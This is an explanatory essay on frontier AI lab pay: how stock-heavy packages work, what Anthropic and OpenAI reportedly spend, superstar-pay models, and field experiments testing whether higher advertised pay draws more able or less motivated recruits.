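# Does paying top salaries attract better AI researchers, or is talent scarce regardless of pay?

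## The two claims and what AI researchers are paid

AI researchers design methods for training AI models, run experiments and decide which results are worth building on. Much of the work on the most capable models happens at a handful of companies called frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies compete for the same people. Average pay per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic has passed a million dollars a year, and the press has reported a few individual offers in the hundreds of millions.

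People disagree about whether that money buys better research teams. One side says top pay attracts the best researchers. Top pay here means total pay (salary, bonus and shares) well above what rival employers offer for the same work. The other side says capable researchers are scarce whatever employers pay, and that employers cannot reliably identify them.

### Where the two claims conflict

The first claim is most convincing for researchers who have choices. A researcher who already earns $1 million will ignore an opening at half that, so a lab that pays poorly never gets to consider them. Higher pay lets a lab consider such people and makes them more likely to accept. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described a small group of researchers who command extraordinary pay while choosing between labs, some of whom have offers that are hard to refuse. The labs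 also act as if pay matters. OpenAI signalled raises for some staff after Meta recruited a number of its researchers, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*.

The second claim looks stronger for the field as a whole. People learn to train very large models mostly by doing it, and few places have the computers for it, so the supply of experienced people grows slowly. Axios observed that the labs hire from the same small pool. A bigger offer then moves a researcher from one lab to another without increasing the total number of researchers. Higher pay also attracts more applicants of every kind, and a lab that cannot tell excellent researchers from merely well-known ones may spend its money on the wrong people.

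Both claims can be true at once. Suppose there are ten capable researchers and three labs, each paying $1 million a year per researcher. Lab A then doubles its pay. The invented numbers below show what could happen.

| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Capable researchers in all | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab pays $1 million | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | $10 million |
| Lab A pays $2 million, rivals still pay $1 million | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | $17 million |
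| Rivals match at $2 million | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | $20 million |
| Some years later, still at $2 million | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | $24 million |

Economists measure such changes with the labour supply elasticity, the percentage rise in available workers when pay rises by one percent. Firm-level supply is how many workers one employer can hire at a given pay while its rivals' pay stays fixed. Lab A raised pay by 100% and its team grew by 75%, from four to seven, so its firm-level elasticity is about 0.75. This figure is rough because economists define elasticity for small changes and Lab A doubled its pay. Market-level supply is how many capable workers are available to all employers combined at a given pay. That number stayed at ten, so the market-level elasticity is zero. Lab A's higher pay got it a better team without making talent any less scarce.

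Lab A's wage bill rose from $4 million to $14 million a year because it hired three people at $2 million each and also raised the pay of its four existing employees to $2 million. Each newcomer therefore added about $3.3 million a year to the wage bill. A lab can avoid the extra cost by paying only the newcomers more, if it accepts that its existing staff may find out.

Once the rivals match Lab A's pay, the same ten people do the same work in the same places for twice the money. If all ten would have stayed in AI research for $1 million, the extra $10 million is economic rent, which is pay above what it takes to keep a person in the occupation. An employer can still benefit from paying rent. While only Lab A paid $2 million, the second million was rent for everyone who received it, since none would have left the field without it, but Lab A gained three researchers by paying it.

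In the last row, two people who would otherwise have gone into finance or physics have trained as AI researchers because of the pay. The total number of researchers has risen by 20% after a 100% rise in pay, so the market-level elasticity is 0.2. At least part of the second million paid to each of those two is not rent, because they would not have entered the field for one million.

All this treats the ten as interchangeable. If they differ in ability, it matters which three moved to Lab A. A selection effect is a change in the quality of a workforce that comes from who joins or leaves, rather than from harder work. Lab A's average rises if the three strongest come, but it can fall if the people who respond most to money are weaker. Axios reported one worry about selection, citing a source who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed concern about new staff who come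 for the money rather than the mission.

"Pay attracts better researchers" is thus a chain of claims, and each link is open to its own test:

1. A higher offer must bring in better applicants, or persuade more of the good ones to accept. The cleanest test varies the pay on otherwise identical job offers.
2. The lab must keep some of its advantage after rivals respond. If they match every offer, it ends up where it started, with a larger wage bill.
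3. For the field as a whole to gain, high pay must increase the number of capable people, whether they are students choosing a subject or scientists at universities, which pay far less than the labs.
4. The lab must recognise ability when it sees it. What counts here is how well publications, interviews and past employers predict later work.
5. The people it hires must stay long enough to repay the cost of getting them.
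6. They must do as well at the new lab as they did at the old one, where they knew the colleagues and the tools.

Even if the supply of good researchers doesn't grow, a single lab can build a better team by hiring them away from its rivals. But it has to be able to recognise them, or it will pay top salaries for an average team.

### How a pay package is built

Salary is the simplest part of pay and, at a frontier lab, usually the smaller one. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that salaries for many OpenAI roles start at over $200,000. A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining. It often makes up for shares the recruit gives up at the old employer, and many contracts require recruits to pay it back if they leave early.

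The rest is stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares or rights to shares, so its value moves with the company's. Two common forms are restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares on a later date, and options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An option has no immediate value while the share trades below that price.

Employees come to own these shares gradually, through a process called vesting. At American technology companies, it typically takes four years, and often nothing vests in the first. Someone who leaves two years into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years forfeits $2 million, and a rival who wants to hire that person has to make up the loss. Quartz reported that OpenAI dropped a six-month wait before awards begin to vest, in a market where researchers change companies often and can ask for money straight away. The change makes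 it easier to join OpenAI, but it also reduces how much employees forfeit if they leave early.

Another drawback of shares in a private company is that there is no open market for them. Labs deal with this through tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. Anthropic was planning one in early February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the sale at $5 billion to $6 billion in its profile *Anthropic*, with current and former employees able to sell at a valuation of about $350 billion. A funding round in late May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so staff who sold in February had secured cash but missed most of the rise in value.

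Even after listing on the stock market, companies normally bar insiders from selling their shares for a period called a lock-up. Anthropic was considering a longer lock-up than usual, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*. When it listed in November 2026, the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, and existing shareholders sold only 24 million (Anthropic, 2026).

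Anthropic also matches its employees' charitable donations. It recorded $2 billion in charges for this in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is more than its entire pay bill for the quarter.

### What the labs pay

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because a company that lists its shares has to publish its accounts. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, uses the amended prospectus to report employee compensation expenses of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million a year, averaged over everyone from researchers to recruiters, and the two figures imply a staff of roughly 5,300. The total almost certainly includes shares, since salaries alone would be far lower.

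Shares make up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's pay bill, or about $830,000 a year for the average employee, according to an estimate based on its results for the quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based compensation and the donation charges, it made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion on the $16.96 billion that Sacra lists. The two results differ by about $3.1 billion. Subtracting $2 billion for donations leaves around $1.1 billion for shares.

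Accounting expense is a poor guide to what employees eventually receive, though. Accountants generally value a share award at its price on the grant date and spread that cost over the vesting period. Later gains go to the employee but are not recorded as pay. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so a grant worth $1 million in March 2025 could have been worth nearly $16 million by May 2026, before subtracting dilution from new shares.

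OpenAI has no public accounts. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) but had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The best-known figure for its pay comes from financial data that the company showed to investors and the *Wall Street Journal* then reported. Stock-based compensation, which is paid on top of salaries, averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people. That figure is a projection for the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, and is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they listed.

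The $1.5 million figure is at least consistent with other reported numbers. Four thousand people at $1.5 million each comes to $6 billion. The Decoder put stock-based compensation at 46.2% of revenue, which is also about $6 billion, based on the $13 billion in revenue given by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

OpenAI's stock compensation looks more alarming as a share of revenue, since the average for 18 earlier technology companies was about 6%. But that share depends as much on revenue as on pay. Anthropic's estimated $1.1 billion for shares is also 6% or 7% of its quarterly revenue, though it gives the average employee more than half as much stock as OpenAI did, because it earns about four times as much revenue per employee as OpenAI did in 2025. OpenAI's $6 billion is also less than 1% of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company by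 the time it filed. Still, OpenAI told investors that stock-based compensation had grown more than fivefold in a single year, Muppidi reported, and it expects compensation costs to rise by a further $3 billion a year through 2030.

These averages cover all staff, and a few very large grants can raise them, so they don't measure a typical researcher's pay. If 100 people at OpenAI had received $20 million each, the other 3,900 would have averaged about $1 million.

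Evidence on individual pay is thinner. For ordinary technical employees, outsiders can establish little beyond the advertised salary of $200,000 or more plus shares. For research scientists, Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told *Fortune* in 2025 that stock grants ran from $2 million to $4 million at a Series D startup, a private company that has raised several rounds of funding. This is one investor's estimate, and it may already be out of date for the largest labs, since $4 million over four years is $1 million a year, less than OpenAI's average for all staff. The largest offers reported in the press are Meta's, at hundreds of millions of dollars and in one case more than $1 billion. Meta has disputed some of these figures.

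### What falling share prices do to pay

Anthropic set its listing price at $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The next day, the price fell as low as $85.12 amid a wider sell-off in technology shares (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets*). By November 24, it was below the listing price (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). It rose 11% on December 4 to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

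The effect on an employee depends on when the company fixed the number of shares. A listed company commonly promises a sum in dollars and converts it into shares around the time of the grant. After that, the employee bears the risk of changes in the share price. A promise of $2 million converted at $111.50 a share comes to about 17,900 shares, which were worth $1.65 million on December 4. Converted at $83, it comes to about 24,100 shares, worth $2.21 million on the same day. Within weeks, the shares of two people with the same offer letter could differ in value by more than half a million dollars. Employees who received their shares in early 2025 have little reason to worry, because those shares are still worth many times what they were at the grant.

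The fall in the share price also hurts the lab. A $2 million share offer takes a third more shares at $83 than at $111.50, so the lab must either dilute other shareholders further or pay recruits more in cash. Recent recruits also become easier for rivals to hire away, because their unvested shares are worth less and cost less to replace.

OpenAI's shares have no daily price, so a fall in the market changes the stated value of its staff's shares only when the next funding round or tender offer sets a new valuation. Until then, that value may be too high, and a candidate weighing an offer has to guess by how much. Even so, Axios reported in August 2026 that some researchers wanted shares in companies like Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible listing.

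Most people value a million dollars in their employer's shares less than a million in cash, because their job and their savings then depend on the same company. People who are more optimistic about the company than the market is may value the shares more. The headline value of a package is therefore an unreliable measure of how much more a lab has offered, which makes any estimate of how strongly researchers respond to pay unreliable too.

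## Why employers bid so much for a few researchers

Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). That is $62.5 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on 49 average employees. Such an offer can make sense even if nobody does the work of 49 people. One explanation from economists is that even a tiny difference in ability can be worth that much if the person's decisions affect something very large.

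### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

*The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, is the classic account of superstar pay. A singer records a song once and copies cost almost nothing, and most listeners won't accept two mediocre songs in place of a good one. A singer who is slightly better than a rival can therefore serve nearly the whole market and may earn many times as much. Similarly, when a researcher at an AI lab finds a better way to train models, the lab can use it on every chip it has at little extra cost.

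Perri (2012) argued in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings in competitive markets that lack the features Rosen assumed. Adler (2005) pointed out in *Stardom and Talent* that economists disagree about how far success reflects talent even in the arts, where much of this research began.

Singers sell to the public, whereas researchers work for employers, so chief executives are a closer comparison. Economists study their pay with assignment models, which work out who ends up at which company, and for how much, when every company can bid for everyone. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), assumed that a better manager raises a company's value by some percentage. The gain in dollars is then

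gain = C × S × (difference in talent)

where S is the value of the company and C measures how strongly talent affects it. The same difference in talent is worth more dollars to a larger company, so larger companies outbid smaller ones and the best manager goes to the largest. Between two neighbours in the ranking, the gap in pay is roughly the gain from having the better of the two at the company that hires them. Adding up these gaps from the bottom of the ranking gives the pay at the top.

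Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to the 500 largest American companies in 2004. The 250th-largest was worth $25 billion, and the median chief executive earned about $8.3 million. Replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would have raised that company's value by only 0.016%, or $4 million. In the model, the best chief executive earns 530% more than the 250th, or over $50 million, so the 250th-largest company would lose money by matching that pay. A company worth $400 billion would gain $64 million from the same 0.016% increase.

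*The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) also found that pay varied mostly because companies differed, and that differences in ability mattered little to shareholders. An earlier version, summarised by Gabaix and Landier, estimated a loss of $25 billion to $37 billion if the top 1,000 chief executives had all been only as able as the 1,000th. Together they earned $5 billion, so shareholders kept most of the value of the extra ability.

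None of these figures measures ability directly. Both models use what companies pay to calculate the differences in ability that would justify it, so they can't show that the companies were right to pay that much. In Gabaix and Landier's model, "talent" means the market's estimate of a person's ability, and they expect true ability to vary more than these estimates do.

The model predicts that pay should follow the size of companies over time. Between 1980 and 2003, both rose about sixfold in the United States. Gabaix and Landier reported in a follow-up that company values fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009 while chief executives' pay fell by 28%, and that over the next two years values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. However, the fit is poor from 1936 to 1970, when executive pay hardly changed.

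If the same logic holds for AI, the premium for the best researchers should grow with spending on computing. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and Sanders and Schneier put expected spending for 2026 at $650 billion, 71% more. If researchers' abilities stayed the same, the extra value of the best one would also rise by 71%.

### What a better researcher is worth to a lab

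Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and has two candidates for one job. If the stronger candidate would make that computing 0.1% more efficient than the other would, hiring that person is worth an extra $10 million a year. If the difference is 1%, it is worth $100 million. This assumes that the lab would otherwise have paid for the extra computing and that the researcher's work affects all of it. If the work affects only a tenth of the computing budget, the gain is a tenth as large.

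The premium a researcher is worth depends on how much more they would contribute than the next-best candidate. A researcher who raises efficiency by 20% is worth no premium if the next-best candidate would do the same.

The value falls quickly if the lab is unsure how much better the candidate who seems stronger is, or if someone else is about to find the same improvement. In the table, "uncertain" means a 20% chance that that candidate is 1% better and an 80% chance that the two are equal.

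| Is the 1% gap certain? | Would someone else find the improvement? | Extra value in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | No | $100 million |
| Uncertain | No | $20 million |
| Certain | Yes, three months later | $25 million |
| Uncertain | Yes, three months later | $5 million |

The figure in the last row is a twentieth of the figure in the first. It would be lower still if the lab might have picked the weaker candidate by mistake. With a one-in-five chance of a 1% gain and a four-in-five chance of a 0.25% loss, for example, the expected premium is zero. Errors in judging ability matter more as budgets grow, because the percentage loss from a mistake applies to the same $10 billion as the gain.

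An improvement can also be worth more than the table shows. If nobody else finds it, the lab saves $100 million every year until a better method replaces it. But researchers talk, publish and change employers, and several groups often work on the same problem. How long a lab keeps such an advantage is probably the hardest number to estimate, and few outsiders can check it.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from early 2026, makes a simpler case for high salaries, arguing that companies planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres may as well spend a small percentage of that on salaries. This is a good reason to care about who directs the computing, but it doesn't justify any particular salary. An extra $62.5 million a year is a small share of a $10 billion computing budget, but the lab still loses money on it unless the researcher makes the computing at least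 0.625% more valuable than the next-best candidate would. With a $2 billion budget, the difference would have to be more than 3%.

### Why the researcher receives the money

A lab won't necessarily pay $100 million more for a researcher who is worth that much more to it. If only one lab can use the researcher's skills, it can offer slightly more than the researcher would earn elsewhere and keep the rest of the value. If a second lab can use those skills too, competition between the two can push the pay higher.

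Suppose the 1% researcher could also work for a smaller lab that spends $2 billion a year on computing. The same 1% is worth $20 million there, so the large lab must offer a premium of just over $20 million and keeps nearly $80 million of the value. If the rival also spends $10 billion, it will bid up to $100 million, and almost all of the value goes to the researcher. Top pay therefore depends on both the number of large labs and their size.

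The history of executive pay gives some support to this. Gabaix and Landier's model fails before 1970, and they suggested that American companies may have trained their own chief executives then and not recruited other companies' managers. They offered a similar explanation for Japan, where company values rose greatly in the 1980s without a comparable rise in executive pay. Both explanations are guesses, and they listed others, including social norms and a larger supply of able managers. AI labs do recruit from each other openly.

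A few companies willing to pay more can raise pay at all the others. In Gabaix and Landier's calculations, if a tenth of companies want to pay twice as much as others of their size, the pay of all chief executives doubles. If a tenth want to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. The increase is larger because the companies willing to pay more compete for managers who would otherwise have gone to larger companies, which then have to pay more to keep them. Gabaix and Landier did not observe this effect, and they called for someone to test it.

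A bidder can also pay too much. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw Apple's AI models, with a package of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Apple declined to make a counteroffer. Either Meta expected other labs to bid for Pang or it offered more than it needed to.

A lab may even have reason to pay a researcher more than the researcher would add to its own profits. Suppose two labs sell to the same customers, and hiring a particular researcher would raise one lab's profits by $30 million a year and lower the other's by $20 million. Each lab is then $50 million a year better off if it hires the researcher than if its rival does, so each will bid up to that amount. The winner may pay almost $50 million for $30 million of extra profit. That leaves it about $20 million worse off than if neither lab had hired the researcher, and about as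 well off as if it had lost.

Hiring a researcher to keep them from a rival makes most sense when a lab has only two or three competitors. With ten, keeping the researcher from one of them mostly helps the other nine. The strategy also fails if the rival can hire someone nearly as good. There is little public evidence that labs bid for this reason. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that OpenAI has given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million to fend off recruiters, but a lab would pay to keep valuable staff even if they were leaving to retire rather than to join a rival.

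### How unequal individual output is

The case for such high bids depends on real differences between people at the top. The most cited evidence is *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), which studied 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. It tested whether individual performance follows a bell curve, with most people near the average, or a power law, in which a few people produce far more than everyone else. The power law fitted better in 186 of the 198 samples.

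The largest group O'Boyle and Aguinis studied was 490,185 academic researchers in 54 fields. They counted the articles each person published in their field's five leading journals over nine and a half years. The top 1% of researchers wrote 10% of the articles, and the top 5% wrote 26%. Someone at about the 99.9th percentile had 25 more articles than the median researcher, while a bell curve would have predicted a gap of six.

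But the sample included only people who had published at least one article in those journals, and the average was below two, so a bell curve had little chance of fitting. Every co-author also gets full credit for an article, however little they did, and a minor article counts as much as a major discovery.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, made a broader version of this criticism. They set out seven conditions for a fair test, including that the data should cover the full range of performers, compare similar jobs and measure what people do, not just the results. The bell curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting these conditions. They concluded that large departures from the curve often result from how performance is measured.

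An employer deciding what to pay cares more about results than behaviour, and results can be very unequal even when skill and effort are not. The shape of the distribution of results matters because it determines how far the best person is ahead of the second-best. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven possible shapes across 229 samples in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017). A distribution with an exponential tail fit best in 75% of the samples. Very high performers exist in such a distribution, but extreme ones are much rarer than under a pure power law.

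In one power-law example from Joo and colleagues, the best of 1,000 people produces over seven times as much as the second-best. In a simple exponential distribution of the same size, the best person is expected to produce about 7.5 times the average and the second-best about 6.5 times, so an employer who misses out on the best can still hire someone who produces only about 13% less.

People in the software industry have long claimed that the best programmers are ten times better than others. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell calls a tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience one of the most replicated results in the field. In a 1966 experiment by Grant and Sackman, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug a program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

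Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the original data, which covered only 12 programmers. The 28 to 1 ratio pooled those who worked at a terminal with those who had to wait two hours for each result. Separating the two groups reduced it to 14 to 1, and leaving out three people who had used a more laborious programming language reduced it to 9.5 to 1. Comparing the best with the worst also guarantees a large ratio, since anyone who tests enough people will eventually find someone very slow.

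Prechelt collected programmers' working times from 61 experiments. The typical programmer in the slower half took about twice as long as the typical one in the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. These figures may understate differences in ability, because participants in most of the experiments could finish sooner by doing worse work.

Much of the gap in productivity between programmers may come from the weakest performers. Nexus Decode's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) describes a Software Engineering Institute study and attributes most of the differences to a few very low performances. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses another set of Prechelt's data to conclude that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, based on a ratio of 3.7 between the 90th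 percentile and the median. But the data are working times, so a programmer at the 90th percentile is slow, and the ratio measures how far slow programmers lag behind the median. An employer with this problem needs to avoid weak hires, and top pay alone does not do that.

Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* analysed developers who had solved the same tasks to an acceptable standard, and also found a few people far ahead of the rest. The top half were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. However, about 30% of the variation was between tasks done by the same developer, who might be fast on one and slow on the next, so some apparent stars had just done unusually well on the tasks measured.

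Jørgensen also cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as everyone else. Tenfold differences in productivity may therefore exist in real workplaces, though some of the programmers worked on the software only part-time.

None of these studies covers researchers at frontier labs. Those researchers may differ more in output than programmers do, because choosing the wrong problem can waste a year, while a fast programmer saves a few days. But the computing-budget example only requires the lab to find someone 1% better than the next-best candidate, not two or ten times better. Studies that compare the top half with the bottom half can't show whether such a person exists.

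### Stars or institutions

In an essay for *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier argue that the labs misunderstand how science works. They call the tenfold engineer a legend and say that building strong institutions is a much better use of money than betting on individuals. They cite a study of papers published from 1900 to 2011, in which larger collaborations had more impact than smaller ones. They also point to LIGO, which first detected gravitational waves, and to Google DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures.

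This is good evidence that important research takes many people, but weak evidence that it hardly matters who they are. It compares large teams with small ones, not similar teams with and without an exceptional member. Teamwork can even make a small difference in ability more valuable, because a researcher who chooses the experiments for 200 colleagues affects far more work than one working alone. DeepMind is also an awkward example because it was hardly a low-paying employer. Its staff cost around $345,000 each at about the time Google bought it in 2014, according to an estimate in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

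Their objection does expose a gap in the model. When Gabaix and Landier extended it from chief executives to whole management teams, they assumed that one manager's talent doesn't affect the value of another's. That assumption often fails for research teams. A lab with excellent tools and helpful colleagues may get nearly as much from the next-best candidate as from the best, in which case the premium for the best should be small. And when 50 people share credit for a result, an outside bidder can easily pay one of them for work the other 49 did.

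Instead of paying one star researcher $62.5 million a year, a lab with a $10 billion computing budget could buy 0.6% more computing or hire dozens of ordinary researchers. The star is worth hiring only if that person would add more than either alternative.

Sanders and Schneier advise universities to spread pay more evenly instead of joining the bidding. The model supports this advice, because for a laboratory that spends $10 million a year on computing, a researcher who is 1% better than the next-best candidate is worth only an extra $100,000.

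## How a higher offer changes who applies and who accepts

A slightly better researcher may be worth $100 million to a lab, but only if that person takes the job. Higher pay should help, because the best candidates usually have the best alternatives and turn down offers that weaker candidates would accept. But it may also attract people who care mostly about money. Economists have tested both effects in real recruitment drives, mostly by randomly varying the advertised pay for the same job.

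### Why better candidates hold out for more

Weiss (1980), in *Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages*, set out the basic model, in which the lowest wage people will accept rises with their ability and employers can't observe that ability precisely. An employer that raises its offer therefore gets better workers on average, even if it picks among applicants at random.

Suppose four researchers would join a lab for at least $700,000, $900,000, $1.2 million and $1.4 million a year, and the ones who require more are better. An offer of $1 million attracts only the first two. An offer of $1.5 million attracts all four, so a lab that picks at random will hire someone better on average, but it still has an even chance of hiring someone who would have joined for $1 million. Higher pay adds better candidates without removing the weaker ones, so the lab gains more if it can tell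 them apart.

The model also explains why a lab might not cut pay even when it turns away most of its applicants. If it cut pay, the most able candidates would be the first to lose interest. Weiss concluded that rejected applicants can't improve their chances by offering to work for less.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) extends the model to include applicants who turn down offers. It assumes that applying takes effort and that a better opportunity may turn up before the employer makes an offer. Higher pay makes each existing applicant more likely to accept, but the applicants it adds have the best alternatives, so they are the most likely to decline. The share of offers accepted could therefore rise or fall.

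Dal Bó and colleagues' model also accounts for motivation, meaning the value people place on the work itself. People apply if that value plus the pay compares well with what they could get elsewhere. A researcher with another offer of $1.3 million will join a lab for $1 million only if the work there is worth at least an extra $300,000 a year to them. At $1.5 million, the lab also attracts people who have the same outside offer but place no special value on its work. Higher pay lowers applicants' average motivation if motivation is unrelated to ability, but can raise it if more able people also tend to be more motivated.

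### An experiment with advertised salaries

In 2011, the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The advertisements left out the salary, and telephone operators told candidates what it was after they had registered. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the pay, not from how the government described the job.

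A three-hour exam drew 2,254 people. Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, which would put their average at roughly the 58th percentile of applicants at the lower-paying sites. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs. Each higher-paying site drew about six applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos a month, compared with about three at each lower-paying site.

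Dal Bó and colleagues checked whether people tried harder on the test because more money was at stake. They counted careless mistakes on easy questions and found no difference between the groups.

Higher pay didn't seem to attract less motivated people either. Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of public-service motivation, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments. This is weaker evidence than the IQ scores, because applicants were describing themselves while competing for a job. Dal Bó and colleagues found mixed results when they asked about actual behaviour, with applicants at the higher-paying sites doing less charity work, for example.

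The government then offered jobs to randomly selected candidates who had passed the IQ test. The share who accepted was 42.9% at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one, a relative increase of 35%. This was partly because recruiters found it easier to reach candidates who expected the higher salary. Some people who turned down 3,750 pesos also accepted when recruiters offered them 5,000 several days later.

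Dal Bó and colleagues combined these results to estimate the elasticity of labor supply to a single employer. The higher-paying sites drew about 26% more applicants, and each selected candidate was 35% more likely to take the job. Together, these effects imply about 70% more hires (1.26 × 1.35 ≈ 1.7) for a salary 33% higher, so the elasticity is a little over 2.

This figure is uncertain because the rise in applications was not statistically significant. Counting only the rise in acceptances gives an elasticity of about 1.1. Earlier studies that Dal Bó and colleagues reviewed, which did not randomise pay, gave estimates from 0.1 to 3.9.

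Higher pay also made up for unattractive postings. At the lower salary, every extra ten kilometres between home and work reduced the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, but at the higher salary distance made almost no difference. J-PAL notes that the study did not test whether the more able applicants did the job better.

### Whether ambitious recruits do worse work

An experiment in Zambia tracked recruits after they were hired, though it varied the advertised career prospects, not pay. In 2010, the government began hiring two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Posters in some districts promised a chance to "boost your career", while posters elsewhere appealed to people who wanted to serve their community. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared the people who responded.

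The career posters drew applicants who were more able on average but less prosocial, meaning less concerned with helping others. Among the most able applicants, however, those drawn by the career posters were no less prosocial than the others. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that able people, who could earn much more elsewhere, are unlikely to apply for a village health job unless they care about the work.

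The hiring panels put a lot of weight on ability, so the people they hired through the career posters were more able and just as prosocial. If the panels had picked at random, these recruits might have been somewhat less prosocial. After hiring, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should mostly reflect who had joined. The recruits from the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the communities they served.

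*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households and sell health products. Their earnings varied widely, so the recruiters could choose which figure to use. Some leaflets advertised earnings of at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), others up to 30,000, and others up to 200,000 (about $59).

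About three women applied for each vacancy in the group with the highest advertised pay, compared with about two in the group with the lowest, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised pay was higher. A separate test, in which women read the recruitment leaflets and described the job, suggests that women treated the pay as a signal of what kind of job it was. Those who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think that earning money came before helping the community.

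The recruits who had seen the highest figure were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those who had seen the lowest, and they carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Selection may not fully explain this, since some of them may have been disappointed to earn far less than 200,000 shillings.

Differences between the experiments make the Ugandan result easier to reconcile with the other two. The highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost 30 times the lowest, while the Mexican salaries differed by a third. Candidates in Uganda also knew little about the job, so they could infer a lot from the advertised pay. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, which gave it much less room than the Zambian panels to choose people who were both able and committed.

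### When higher pay attracts the wrong skills

The basic model assumes that people who demand higher pay are better at the job. Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, tested this by hiring villagers in Malawi to sort beans for a payment per unit. Each day, participants chose the lowest rate they would accept, from 5 to 25 kwacha, and then drew a rate at random. Those who drew at least their minimum worked at the rate they had drawn, and the rest did not work that day. Nobody could gain by exaggerating their minimum, because it had no effect on the draw.

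This design let Guiteras and Jack separate selection from effort. Among people who stated the same minimum but drew different rates, any systematic difference in output comes from the pay. To see whether people who demand more are better workers, they could compare people who drew the same rate but had stated different minimums.

Among 689 participants paid to sort beans, raising the rate by 10 kwacha increased output by about 0.2 units a day, from an average of 7.35. However, people who had demanded 10 kwacha more sorted about as many beans as the others or slightly fewer. This negative effect was small and appeared only among men.

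According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets in Malawi*, a likely explanation is that Malawian men had other job options that required different skills. A man who earns good money carrying sacks will demand more to sort beans without being any better at sorting. Similarly, a researcher with a talent for fundraising may ask a lab for more pay because they could raise money for a startup instead. The basic model's assumption is more plausible for a researcher whose best alternative is the same job at another lab.

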